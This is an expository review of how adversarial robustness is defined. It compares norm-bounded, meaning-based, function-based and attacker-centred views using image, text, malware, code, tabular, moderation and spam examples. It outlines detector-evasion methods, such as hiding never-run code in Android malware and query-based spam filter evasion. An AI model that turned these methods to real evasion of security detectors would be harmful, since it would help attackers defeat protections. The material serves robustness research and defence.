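To find such images, Song and colleagues trained a generator to produce images of a chosen digit. They then searched for images that a classifier got wrong, such as an intended 0 that it classified as a 7. They produced 1,000 for each digit and showed each image to five online workers, who could name the digit or say that it was not a legitimate one. For images made to fool a classifier certified against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a majority of the workers saw the intended digit in 88.8% of cases. The certificate guaranteed that no attack within that limit could succeed on more than 5.8% of the images it covered.

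The 88.8% is the share of sampled images that were valid, and it varied from 57% for the digit 1 to 96% for the digit 8. It differs from a usual attack success rate because every image in the sample had already fooled the classifier. The certificate remained correct despite the attack because it covered only small changes to existing images.

A definition this broad is awkward because it includes every ordinary mistake, such as an unaltered photograph that a model gets wrong. Robustness then becomes accuracy on all recognisable images, and the only thing that distinguishes an attack is that somebody searched for the error.

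Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, accepted this and designed a contest around it. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird" or "bicycle" or declines to answer. Attackers could then inspect the model's code and submit any image they liked, including an ordinary photograph found by trial and error. An attack would succeed if all the human judges agreed that the image was unambiguously one of the two and the model gave the other answer. One such mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize fund. The rules also required each model to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images, without error, so that defenders could not win with a model that always declined.

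The design uses a task on which people rarely disagree, so it can restore the worst-case requirement that τ-semantic robustness gives up. But a platform that has to decide whether posts are harassment can't exclude the ambiguous ones, because it receives many of them.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, keeps the starting image but drops the limit on how far it can change. An altered image x' is adversarial if

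o(x') = o(x) and f(x') ≠ o(x),

given that the model was right about x. This covers rotations, blur and other visible changes, as long as the correct label survives. Borji considers the usual reason for requiring invisibility, which is that otherwise somebody would notice the altered traffic sign and report it. His answer is that nobody can watch every input to a system that runs at scale. A company that checks millions of faces automatically does so precisely to avoid having a person look at each one, and an attacker can wait until no one is looking. He also wants the problem to be harder, because he suspects that the limit has kept researchers working on kinds of model that could never match human vision.

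Other researchers who dropped the norm kept some requirement about appearance. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) describes a contest that set no norm limit and allowed large, visible changes to photographs. Five annotators voted on whether each altered image kept its meaning and graded its quality. Because quality counted, the winning team still looked for the smallest change that would work, measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

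Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, go further and write imperceptibility into the definition. They start with an image that has one correct label, which the model gets right, and an alteration that no norm in pixel space describes. The altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

- **The meaning survives:** the label that people most often give is the same for both images.
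- **The attack works:** the model's answer differs from that label.
- **The change is hard to notice:** when people rate how modified the images look, the average ratings of altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ, which the researchers set at 0.2.

This excludes Song and colleagues' digits, because they have no original. The last condition also excludes a photograph with an obviously recoloured background that every viewer labels correctly but the model mislabels. Borji's definition counts that as a failure. The condition is also hard to meet, and none of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested on people met it. So "unrestricted" now has several meanings. For Song and colleagues it means that anything recognisable counts, while in SCOOTER it means that a change to the pixels may be large but must still look natural. Only the first is a definition by meaning,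 since the second also depends on what a viewer would notice.

### Who decides whether the meaning survived

The main objection to these definitions is that they all need a judge, and a model acting as judge can itself be fooled, as Mangal and colleagues warned.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows how a faulty check on meaning can distort results. Many attacks on text classifiers use a second model to check that the altered sentence still means the same. In one example, the attacked model correctly classified "Two bearded men sit side by side" as implying "Two men are sitting down". The attack changed the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly classified the pair as a contradiction. But the checking model wrongly gave the original and altered sentences a similarity of 0.93 out of 1, so the usual scoring would record a successful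 attack.

Morris then compared how often each kind of mistake occurs. One search replaced words with synonyms to fool the classifier, and another replaced at least three words with their opposites to fool the judge. At any similarity threshold, the first search succeeded more than twice as often as the second. An automatic judge is therefore useful, but a success rate that relies on one contains an unknown number of errors.

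Defenders of the meaning view can draw on Michel and colleagues, who say that the definition of an adversarial example should be separate from the method used to measure similarity. A poor measure doesn't make the definition wrong, and better judges can replace worse ones without changing it. This seems right, and the norm-bounded view also needs people to check that labels are stable. It needs less checking, though, because a person can check a sample of tiny changes and reasonably expect the rest to be similar, whereas two rewrites of a sentence may have little in common. How well human judges agree is a separate empirical question, and it is harder to answer when the meaning depends on a picture and its caption together.

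Another reply is to list the alterations in advance. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this for programs that compare texts by their embeddings. For each text, someone declares a finite set of edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms, and a finite set that change it, such as negations or different quantities. The certificate compares the largest distance that any edit in the first set moves the embedding with the smallest distance that any edit in the second set moves it. If the squared distances are 0.3 and 0.5, a threshold in the gap of 0.2 can separate the two sets. If they are reversed, some edit that preserves the meaning moves the embedding further than one that changes it, and no threshold will work. The proof is simple arithmetic and requires no judgment from a model, but it covers only the listed edits, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker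 who thinks of another paraphrase.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, try to cover sentences that are not on the list. They generate rewrites of a sentence, embed them all, and draw a box around the points. A verifier then checks whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. Because the rewrites determine the box's shape, it follows the meaning more closely than a ball does. In their experiments, these boxes were easier to verify than balls and more likely to contain rewrites that had not been used to draw them. *When to Trust AI*, a 2023 survey of certification methods, calls for more work of this kind.

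The boxes still depend on the quality of the rewrites. One task was to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model rephrased one such question, "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is not a question about being human. If that sentence falls inside the box, the verifier proves that the classifier will always misclassify it.

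Other rewrites in the same study changed the meaning without changing the correct answer. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" reverses part of "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", but both are questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. "How many years will I be contagious?" differs slightly from "How long will I be contagious?" A system that only has to recognise medical questions should treat these two alike, but one that has to answer them should not. Whether two inputs count as having the same meaning in a robustness test therefore depends on what the system is supposed to do with them.

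## The case for defining robustness by intended function

"Intended function" can refer to the function of the input or of the model. The input's function limits the template's allowed set, A(x). Malware that steals passwords, for example, must still steal them after its author has disguised it, because a disguise that breaks the malware is useless to the author. The model's function determines the reference judgement, o(x'). A malware detector is meant to catch malware, so it must also catch the disguised version.

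### Inputs that must keep working

DREBIN, a well-known detector of malicious Android apps, represents each app as a long list of zeros and ones that record whether the app has certain components, such as permission to send text messages or a particular web address. A simple model adds up a weight for each component present and flags the app if the total is above zero. An attacker who knows the weights can easily work out which entries to change, but making a working app with those entries is hard because no general method turns such a list back into a program. Photographs don't pose this problem, since anyone who can choose the pixel values can make the picture.

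Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the lists the feature space and the real objects the problem space. They define an attack as a series of changes to the real object, which must meet four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker is able to make the changes. Some attackers can add code to an app, for example, but cannot safely remove any.
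- **Preserved semantics:** x' behaves like x on every test in a chosen set.
- **Plausibility:** x' looks like a genuine object of its kind to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the changes survive routine cleaning, such as a tool that deletes code that can never run.

Researchers have to spell out all four constraints for each kind of input. For a standard attack on image classifiers, Pierazzi and colleagues list the same norm limit under both preserved semantics and plausibility. Software needs a separate test for each, because a program can still work and yet look suspicious.

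The constraints also make the effect of a change hard to predict. Write φ(x) for an app's list of features and δ for the change the attacker wants to make to it. The altered app's list is then

φ(x') = φ(x) + δ + η,

where η stands for side-effect features, the extra entries that change because the app has to keep working. Suppose an app scores 0.4 and the attacker wants to add a harmless-looking component with a weight of −0.6. That alone would bring the score down to −0.2, and the app would pass. But if the component works only with an extra permission whose weight is +0.3, the score is 0.1 and the detector still flags the app.

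Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack with a real object is possible only if an attack on the feature list is possible under the corresponding constraints. So a detector that withstands every change to the list that those constraints permit also withstands attacks with real apps. The reverse does not follow, because a list that fools the detector may not correspond to any working app. A test on feature lists can therefore understate a detector's robustness. It can also overstate it, if the test allows only a few changes and a real attacker can make hundreds.

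Their experiment used about 170,000 Android apps, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attack copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and placed each piece behind a condition that is always false, so that the code would never run. They built the conditions from logic puzzles that are hard to solve automatically, so that a cleaning tool would not notice that the code never runs. They attacked the DREBIN detector and a hardened version of it that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. The software that inserted the code failed on between 10% and 27% of the apps, depending on the setting. All the other apps fooled the detector, and most took less than 100 seconds each to alter. The hardened version required more changes, but the resulting apps looked little different from those that fooled the ordinary one, so counting changed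 features had overstated its robustness.

A later re-test showed that an attack's measured success can depend heavily on how the altered apps' behaviour is tested. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked their apps by installing and running them on a simulated phone. When Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) ran the original attack code against DREBIN in *DroidBreaker*, it built only 4 of 100 apps, and none of those ran properly on a real phone. Android checks an app's code for errors as the app starts, and some of the inserted code failed that check even though it was never meant to run. After repairs, all the apps built and started, but at least 12 of the 50 that were compared with their originals behaved differently. The general conclusion still holds, because Scano and colleagues' own attack makes much smaller changes, fooled the same two detectors every time, and left 46 of 50 apps working as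 before. But counting broken malware as a success inflates the success rate, just as counting sentences whose meaning has changed does.

Requiring identical behaviour can also be too strict. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who must preserve a given input's content from one who can submit anything that carries the payload. A malware author is usually the second kind. An altered program that steals the same passwords but no longer shows its original welcome screen fails a test of identical behaviour, even though it still does everything its author wanted.

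### Source code that must behave identically

The same idea applies to source code, where it can also help a defender who wants to rewrite a program so that an attacker's AI system fails to find its security flaws. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, studied this with AI agents, which are models that can run tools and work through a task in many steps. Each agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. Running both versions shows whether the answer is correct, without anyone having to judge it.

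Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents often found a flaw in one version of a program and missed the same flaw in the next. In one networking library, a programmer had moved a few lines into a separate function without changing what the program did. On the new version, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out. The researchers then collected common edits of this kind from about 2,000 real changes to C and C++ programs, and had a model apply 21 types of edit to new programs.

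To check that a rewritten program behaved like the original, they rebuilt it and ran the project's own tests. They also spent 48 hours feeding automatically generated inputs to the original program, then replayed those inputs on the new version and compared the outputs. They then confirmed that the flaw was still there. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees equivalence. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave identically, so they had to rely on a finite set of tests instead of a proof.

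Averaged over all agents and types of edit, the success rate fell from 32.8% on the original programs to 19.1% on the rewritten ones. The researchers also compared their natural edits with the artificial ones used in earlier robustness studies, such as renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the coding tool Codex, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the originals, 45.0% after artificial edits and 36.8% after natural ones. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol which edit they had applied, it recovered 25.9 percentage points on the artificial edits but only 3.5 on the natural ones.

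This matters for older results on models that label code as safe or vulnerable. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models got worse when researchers rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, but one, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. That figure covers a short list of rewrites, such as reversing a comparison or changing the form of a loop, and may not hold for the larger reorganisations programmers make every day. A detector's accuracy on unaltered code is also a poor guide to its robustness, since *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between the two.

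Equivalence is easier to check in code than in ordinary language, because researchers can run two versions of a program and compare the results, whereas they have to ask people whether two sentences mean the same thing. The comparison can miss differences that the tests don't cover, but anyone can add more tests.

### Tables whose fields must agree

An altered row in a table has to remain a record that could exist. Banks, for example, often store a category such as the payment method as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. An attack designed for images may put 0.4 under "card" and 0.7 under "transfer". Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, treat such a row as invalid, along with any row with a 1 in two of these columns or in none.

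Fields also depend on each other. *FraudBench* (2026), a robustness test for models that assess financial risk, requires amounts to be positive and related loan fields to be consistent with each other. An interest-free loan of €12,000 over 24 months has a monthly payment of €500. If an attack changes only the payment, to €450, the total is €1,200 short and the record is impossible, even though the change is just €50. Squaring each discrepancy and adding the squares gives a score that is zero only when the row is consistent. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) uses this score for credit data with six such relationships.

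*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, sorts constraints on rows into three kinds: which fields an attacker can change, what values each field can take, and how the fields relate. Only 13 of the reviewed studies dealt with all three. If a constraint is missing, the attack produces impossible rows, and if the constraints are too tight, the test misses attacks that would work.

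Silva and colleagues keep implausible rows in the results but give them less weight. Their tool measures how far each altered row is from the original and compares this with a threshold T, calculated from typical values in the data and the number of categories. A row within the threshold counts fully. If it exceeds the threshold by an amount u, no greater than T, its weight is

1 − 0.9u / T.

With T = 10, a row at a distance of 15 counts as 0.55 of a success and a row at 20 counts as 0.1. The weight keeps shrinking at larger distances but never reaches zero. Invalid categories add to the distance only if the row is already over the threshold. This weighting makes the score smoother, but it conflicts with the purpose of the constraints. If the bank's software would reject a row with two payment methods, the attacker cannot submit it, and it should not count at all.

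A valid row may also be useless to the attacker. A launderer who reduces a transfer from €9,000 to €9 has a consistent record but has moved almost no money. The constraints researchers write for tables mostly describe valid records. They do not cover what the attacker needs the record to accomplish or what each change would cost him.

### Comparing the answer with the right thing

For malware, preserving the function also preserves the correct label. If the altered program still steals passwords, it is still malware, so o(x') = o(x). In tabular data, the correct label can change even when the function is preserved. A launderer who deposits €9,999 to stay below the €10,000 reporting limit has a valid record that serves the purpose just as well, but the correct label has changed. The correct label then has to be determined separately, based on the model's task.

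Diochnos and colleagues name the three comparisons described earlier. In each, an attacker can change x to any x' within a distance ε. The attack succeeds if at least one such x' satisfies f(x') ≠ f(x) under the prediction-change reading, f(x') ≠ o(x) under the corrupted-instance reading, and f(x') ≠ o(x') under the error-region reading.

Suppose a country bans driving with 0.5 grams or more of alcohol per litre of blood. A driver's level is x = 0.45, and ε = 0.1, so the altered value can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. One model has learned the legal limit perfectly, and another has learned a limit of 0.6.

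| Reading | Model with threshold 0.5 | Model with threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | Fails | Passes |
| Corrupted instance | Fails | Passes |
| Error region | Passes | Fails |

At x' = 0.52, the perfect model's output changes from "legal" to "illegal", which is correct for 0.52. It still fails the first two tests, because "illegal" differs from both its output at 0.45 and the correct label for 0.45. The other model outputs "legal" throughout the range, so it passes those two tests. It fails the last test because it misclassifies every value from 0.5 to 0.55.

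Which reading is right depends on what the change represents. If the driver has had another drink, the correct answer is the one for 0.52. If someone has tampered with the blood sample, the court still needs the answer for the driver's real level of 0.45, so the corrupted-instance reading applies. In that case even a model with the correct threshold can fail, because it receives only the altered level. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region reading in general, because it is the only one that guarantees that the model misclassifies x' in every successful attack.

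The choice can make a large difference to the score. In the earlier example of a loan that depends on two ticked boxes, suppose the model has learned to require those two and 18 others. On a form filled in at random, each box has an even chance of being ticked. An attacker then has to tick ten boxes on average to change the model's answer, because the model requires all 20 and about half are blank. But the attacker has to tick only one on average to make the model wrong. Once both necessary boxes are ticked, the correct answer is "approve", and the model almost always still refuses. The prediction-change reading therefore makes the model look ten times as robust as it is.

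A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the work, objected that the error-region definition differs from earlier ones only when a small change can alter the correct class. The distinction therefore doesn't matter for most photographs, but it does for rules about deposits, loans and alcohol, which are designed to treat some nearly identical inputs differently.

All three readings still limit the attacker to changes of size ε. On the intended-function view, this limit should go, since a system should handle any input within its job. Głuch and Urbanke (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness*, warn that removing every restriction makes the problem degenerate, because an attacker who finds one input that the model gets wrong can submit it in place of every other input and always succeed. They add that a defender could easily block that input, but the attacker would then vary it and the defender would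 have to block the variations too.

To avoid this, they propose an attacker who can find the model's mistakes in the proportions in which they naturally occur, with no limit on how far x' can be from x. Such an attacker is dangerous because the mistakes have no pattern that would make them easy to detect, but developers can learn from each attack something the model has yet to learn. Głuch and Urbanke prove that a model can learn from these attacks with far fewer examples than standard theory requires. If the target error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, the standard requirement grows a hundredfold, while theirs grows as a power of a logarithm, and that logarithm only doubles. The proof assumes that there is a correct rule and that it stays the same throughout. Spammers are also unlikely to sample a filter's mistakes in their natural proportions, and will tend to reuse whatever worked last time.

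### A written policy as the standard

A written policy defines what a moderation classifier should do. Suppose a platform bans insults aimed at people because of their religion, but allows users to quote such insults to condemn them. The reference judgement o(x') is "remove" if the altered post x' breaks this rule and "keep" otherwise. The table shows four ways of altering a post that insults another user's religion.

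| Alteration | Same meaning? | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Replace some letters with look-alikes | Yes | Remove |
| Substitute a different insult about the same religion | No | Remove |
| Add "A man shouted this at my mother today" | No | Keep |
| Insult the user's football team instead | No | Keep |

A test that requires the meaning to stay the same covers only the first row. The second is just as useful to someone who wants to harass the user, and a classifier that misses it does not serve its intended function. In the last two rows, a classifier that removes every version is wrong, though it would pass the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests. Under the intended-function definition, a classifier is also not robust if small additions to a post make it delete people's complaints about abuse.

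The correct label for the same post can also depend on the policy. A graphic description of an injury may be acceptable on a forum for surgeons and banned in a children's game. A classifier used by both services can therefore be robust for one and not the other, so its robustness score can't be interpreted without knowing the policy.

Sometimes the policy depends on facts that the classifier never receives. Gilmer and colleagues describe an attacker who tries to get compromising pictures of someone past a platform's automatic filter. If the platform allows such pictures when the person shown consents, two identical files can require different answers. No classifier that receives only the file can get both right. It makes sense to count this as a failure of the whole moderation system, which could ask for proof of consent, and to leave it out of the classifier's robustness score.

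The main objection is that policies are vague. Words such as "harassment" and "graphic" have no exact boundary, so for some posts there may be no agreed o(x'). But a vague rule still has clear cases, and researchers can report the disputed ones separately. Suppose trained moderators agree about 800 of 1,000 altered posts, and the classifier is wrong about 80 of those. Its error rate over all 1,000 posts is then between 8%, if it is right about every disputed post, and 28%, if it is wrong about every one. Reporting that range is more honest than dropping the disputed posts, which would give a single figure of 10% and hide the uncertainty. The disputed posts also matter because attackers have a reason to write posts that are hard to judge. A policy can also require the classifier to send doubtful posts to a person, in which case doing so is a correct answer.

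Policies also change, so a robust classifier may later fail even if it and the test posts stay the same. This is inconvenient but correct if the classifier's job has changed. Researchers can record the date of the policy they used, keep the altered posts and relabel them when the rules change. A mathematical guarantee that small edits won't change the classifier's answer would still hold under a new policy, even where that policy has made the answer wrong.

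A more serious problem is that the company that runs the classifier usually writes the policy too. If it defined a violation as whatever its classifier removes, the classifier would score perfectly under the error-region reading. The reference judgement is therefore useful only if people settle it before the test and without looking at the model's answers. Ideally, some of those people would come from outside the company.

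Even an independent reading of the policy can leave a loophole. If the rules ban cigarette advertisements but don't mention vapes, a classifier that allows a vape advertisement has applied the rules correctly, but the seller has still reached the customers the platform meant to protect.

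## The case for starting from the attacker

The vape seller cares whether the advertisement reaches customers and whether getting it there costs less than the sales are worth, not whether the classifier applied the platform's rules correctly. On the attacker view, researchers begin with a threat model, which is a description of what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. They then work out the allowed set from that.

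### Spam filtering as a game

This approach is older than research on adversarial images. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to add harmless words to their messages and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers adjusted the filters, spammers found new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled this contest as a game in which both sides have costs and rewards. The filter's owner gains from correct answers and loses from mistakes, with a much larger penalty for blocking a genuine email than for missing spam. The spammer gains a fixed amount when a message gets through and pays for each change. The spammer alters x into x' only if

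cost of changing x into x' < gain from getting through.

A spammer can change a message as much as they like, as long as it still helps to sell the product.

The study's naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight according to how much more common it is in spam than in genuine email. It adds up the weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold, and adding "agenda" would lower the total by 1.5, "regards" by 1.0 and "seminar" by 0.8. No two of these words are enough, so the spammer needs all three. If each word costs 1 unit to add, the disguise costs 3 units, which is worthwhile for a spammer who gains 20 units from a delivered message.

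Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that anticipates this. For each message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that a profit-seeking spammer would have turned into that message. A message with just enough harmless words to pass therefore becomes suspicious.

They tested both filters on 2,412 genuine and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the gain of 20, the attacker could add or replace up to 20 words, or add up to 200 characters.

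| What the spammer does | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter did about as well against spam with added words as the ordinary filter had done against unaltered spam. But it was given the spammer's exact costs and gain, and the simulated spammer acted as if the filter had not adapted. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, neither side settled on a stable strategy. Words that spammers added in one round counted as signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful to spammers again.

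### The cheapest message that passes

Spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed instead that a spammer has a test account behind the filter and can send messages to it to see which ones arrive. The spammer also has an ideal message s, the one that would sell the most, and each departure from it has a cost. If xᵢ is 1 when message x contains word i and 0 when it does not, the cost of sending x is

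a(x) = a₁|x₁ − s₁| + a₂|x₂ − s₂| + … + aₙ|xₙ − sₙ|,

where aᵢ is the cost of adding or removing word i. Removing the product's name would cost more than removing most other words. The filter's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all the messages that it lets through. Robustness becomes a price, the least that a spammer has to sacrifice to get a message delivered.

Lowd and Meek also showed how to find a nearly optimal message when every word change counts equally. The spammer starts with a genuine email that passes the filter and changes it one word at a time towards the ideal message, keeping each change only if the result still passes. The spammer then looks for a single other change that could replace two of the remaining differences. When no such improvement is left, the message has at most twice as many differences from the ideal message as it needs to pass the filter.

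In practice the method did better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients, then attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists. In over half of the successful runs, the message needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. Against the naive Bayes filter, a spammer who could use 23,000 dictionary words typically had to change 23 words and send 261,000 test messages. With only the 1,000 most common words, the message needed 34 changes but only 25,000 tests. A spammer can send fewer tests by accepting more changes to the message, and a filter's owner can force more changes by limiting how many tests anyone can run. Between 16% and 28% of the runs, depending on the filter, failed at the start because swapping words in the two example emails never revealed a word that affected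 the filter's decision.

### Four questions about the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most work on defending image classifiers had lost its connection to real attackers. They define an adversarial example as any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whether or not it resembles another input. Researchers who claim to improve security then have to say what the attacker wants, knows and can submit, and who moves first.

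Some attackers need a particular wrong answer. Someone impersonating an employee to a face scanner needs it to output that employee's name, whereas a spammer only has to avoid the label "spam". Making the classifier more robust will not stop an attacker who can get what they want without causing a labelling error.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model and its training data has white-box access, while one who can only submit inputs and see the answers has black-box access. The system's owner may limit how many inputs a black-box attacker can submit.

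The problem also depends on who moves first. If the attacker commits to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train the model to recognise them, but a defender who moves first needs a model that withstands methods nobody has tried yet. The usual image test assumes that the defender moves first, whereas in spam filtering, developers and spammers can each respond to what the other has done.

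For the inputs themselves, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom.

| Kind of input | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell the altered input from a given original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The altered input keeps the content of a given original | Illegal stream of a boxing match |
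| Non-suspicious input | The input looks genuine to a person | Disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | The input carries the payload | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | None | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

In the pay-per-view case, a pirate wants to stream a boxing match without triggering the software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers have to be able to follow the fight, but they know the stream is illegal and will tolerate odd cropping or a large added border. Pirates have even filmed a television screen. These changes are very large in any ℓp norm, and the viewers who see them want the attacker to succeed.

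Malware authors have still more freedom, because they only have to preserve the payload. Some write viruses that encrypt their own code differently in each copy. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such an author would pick a random malicious file and change only a few of the features that a detector measures, yet two of the defences they reviewed relied on this assumption. They add that an imperfect detector can still be useful if the features it uses are hard for an attacker to change.

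The stop sign is the most common example in papers on small changes. An attacker supposedly alters a sign so subtly that people see nothing wrong, and a self-driving car fails to stop. Someone who wants to cause a crash could more easily knock the sign down or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Making the sign classifier robust to tiny changes would not protect the car when a sign is covered or missing.

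Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers need their changes to be indistinguishable from the original input, but found no compelling example. A subtler change would often help an attacker, for example by delaying detection, but an attacker who couldn't manage it would use a more obvious one. Their 2018 search does not prove that no such case exists.

They also propose a simple check, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs unchanged until the model gets one wrong. Many defences against small changes make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 36, it raises overall accuracy only when more than 4/(4 + 36), or 10%, of inputs are attacks. For one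 real defence, this threshold was 7.1%.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He thought the total number of inputs a model gets wrong matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find those errors, repeat them and reuse them against other models. On this view, a model could make slightly more ordinary errors and still be safer. Both positions require an estimate of what attackers will do, which a norm cannot provide.

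### Cost in place of distance

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that researchers largely stopped using attackers' costs when work on adversarial images took off, and argue for bringing them back, at least for tabular data. A fraudster can say what it costs to change a payment from $200 to $201, or to switch from an Android phone to an iPhone, but nobody can say whether either change is imperceptible.

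They define the allowed set by a budget:

A(x) = all feasible x' with c(x, x') ≤ B,

where c(x, x') is the cost of turning x into x' and B is what the attacker can spend. Unlike a norm, c can handle categories as easily as numbers, and it can make an increase more expensive than a decrease. Kireev and colleagues do not require the altered record to keep its correct label. If it is feasible, affordable and gets the attacker the desired answer, they count it as a threat.

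A budget alone leaves out what the attack earns. They therefore define its utility as

u(x') = g(x') − c(x, x'),

where g(x') is the attacker's gain. In this version an attacker goes ahead only if the utility reaches some minimum.

Suppose a fraudulent payment would earn €500, but the bank's detector flags it. The fraudster could get the payment through by switching to an email address from a more trusted provider, which costs €20, or to a different type of stolen card, which costs €700. If categories are stored as columns of zeros and ones, each switch changes two entries by 1.

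| Change | ℓ2 distance | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different email provider | √2 ≈ 1.41 | €20 | €480 |
| Different card type | √2 ≈ 1.41 | €700 | −€200 |

No norm limit includes the profitable email change and excludes the unprofitable card change. With ε = 1, both are outside the ball, and the detector can pass the test while the fraudster makes €480 by changing the email. With ε = 1.5, both are inside, and the bank may lose accuracy to stop a card change that would lose the fraudster money. Limiting the attacker's spending to €500 allows only the email change, but that limit is right only for this payment. If the fraud earned €2,000, the fraudster could change the card and make a profit of €1,300.

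The detector also doesn't have to stop every attempt. If the fraudster has to spend the €20 before learning whether the payment will pass, and a share p of attempts succeed, the average profit per attempt is 500p − 20 euros, which is negative when p is below 4%. A detector that lets 3% of these payments through fails a worst-case test, even though the fraudster loses an average of €5 per attempt.

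Kireev and colleagues suggest also counting the risk of getting caught as a cost of the attack. For example, if an odd-looking device adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an arrest that would cost the fraudster €1,000, it adds €100 to the average cost of the attack.

They tested the idea on Twitter accounts, online payments and home-loan applications. In the payments data, the attacker could change the card type, the email provider and the device. The attacker could fool one undefended neural network with nearly every payment in the test data, fraudulent or genuine, at an average profit of $125.

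Kireev and colleagues then trained some models to resist attackers with the same budget for every record, and others to resist attackers who would spend more where there was more to gain. Fixed-budget training did little to protect the loan model from attackers who cared about profit, and at some settings it raised their profit. Training that took the gain into account worked better against these attackers and about as well against those with a fixed budget.

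The simplest defence is to ignore every field that an attacker can change. On the Twitter data this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so a more elaborate defence could add almost nothing. On the loan data it lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, which is close to chance. A bank could not learn from a norm-bounded test which of these cases it faces, because finding out requires knowing which fields an attacker can change.

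### What real attackers do

The available evidence suggests that real attackers mostly use simple methods that need few resources. Attacks in research usually compute gradients, which show how the model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no case that involved gradients.

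They also examined phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, using data from a security firm's detector. The detector sends pages it cannot classify confidently to human analysts, and most of those pages were unlike anything in its training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that 100 of 4,600 pages sent to analysts were adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

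This sample can't show how common sophisticated attacks are, because an attack that worked perfectly would leave the detector confident that the page was safe, and no analyst would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the claim in their title. Attackers may also use simple tricks because they still work. If detectors learned to recognise cropped logos, some attackers would probably move on to something harder, as the spammers did.

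Real systems also restrict attackers more than most experiments do. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system delays its response and bases it on several layers, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar gap for commercial online image classifiers. Earlier papers had claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks were less effective against the real services.

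Even the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 queries but submitted first, so an attacker in a hurry might prefer its approach. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

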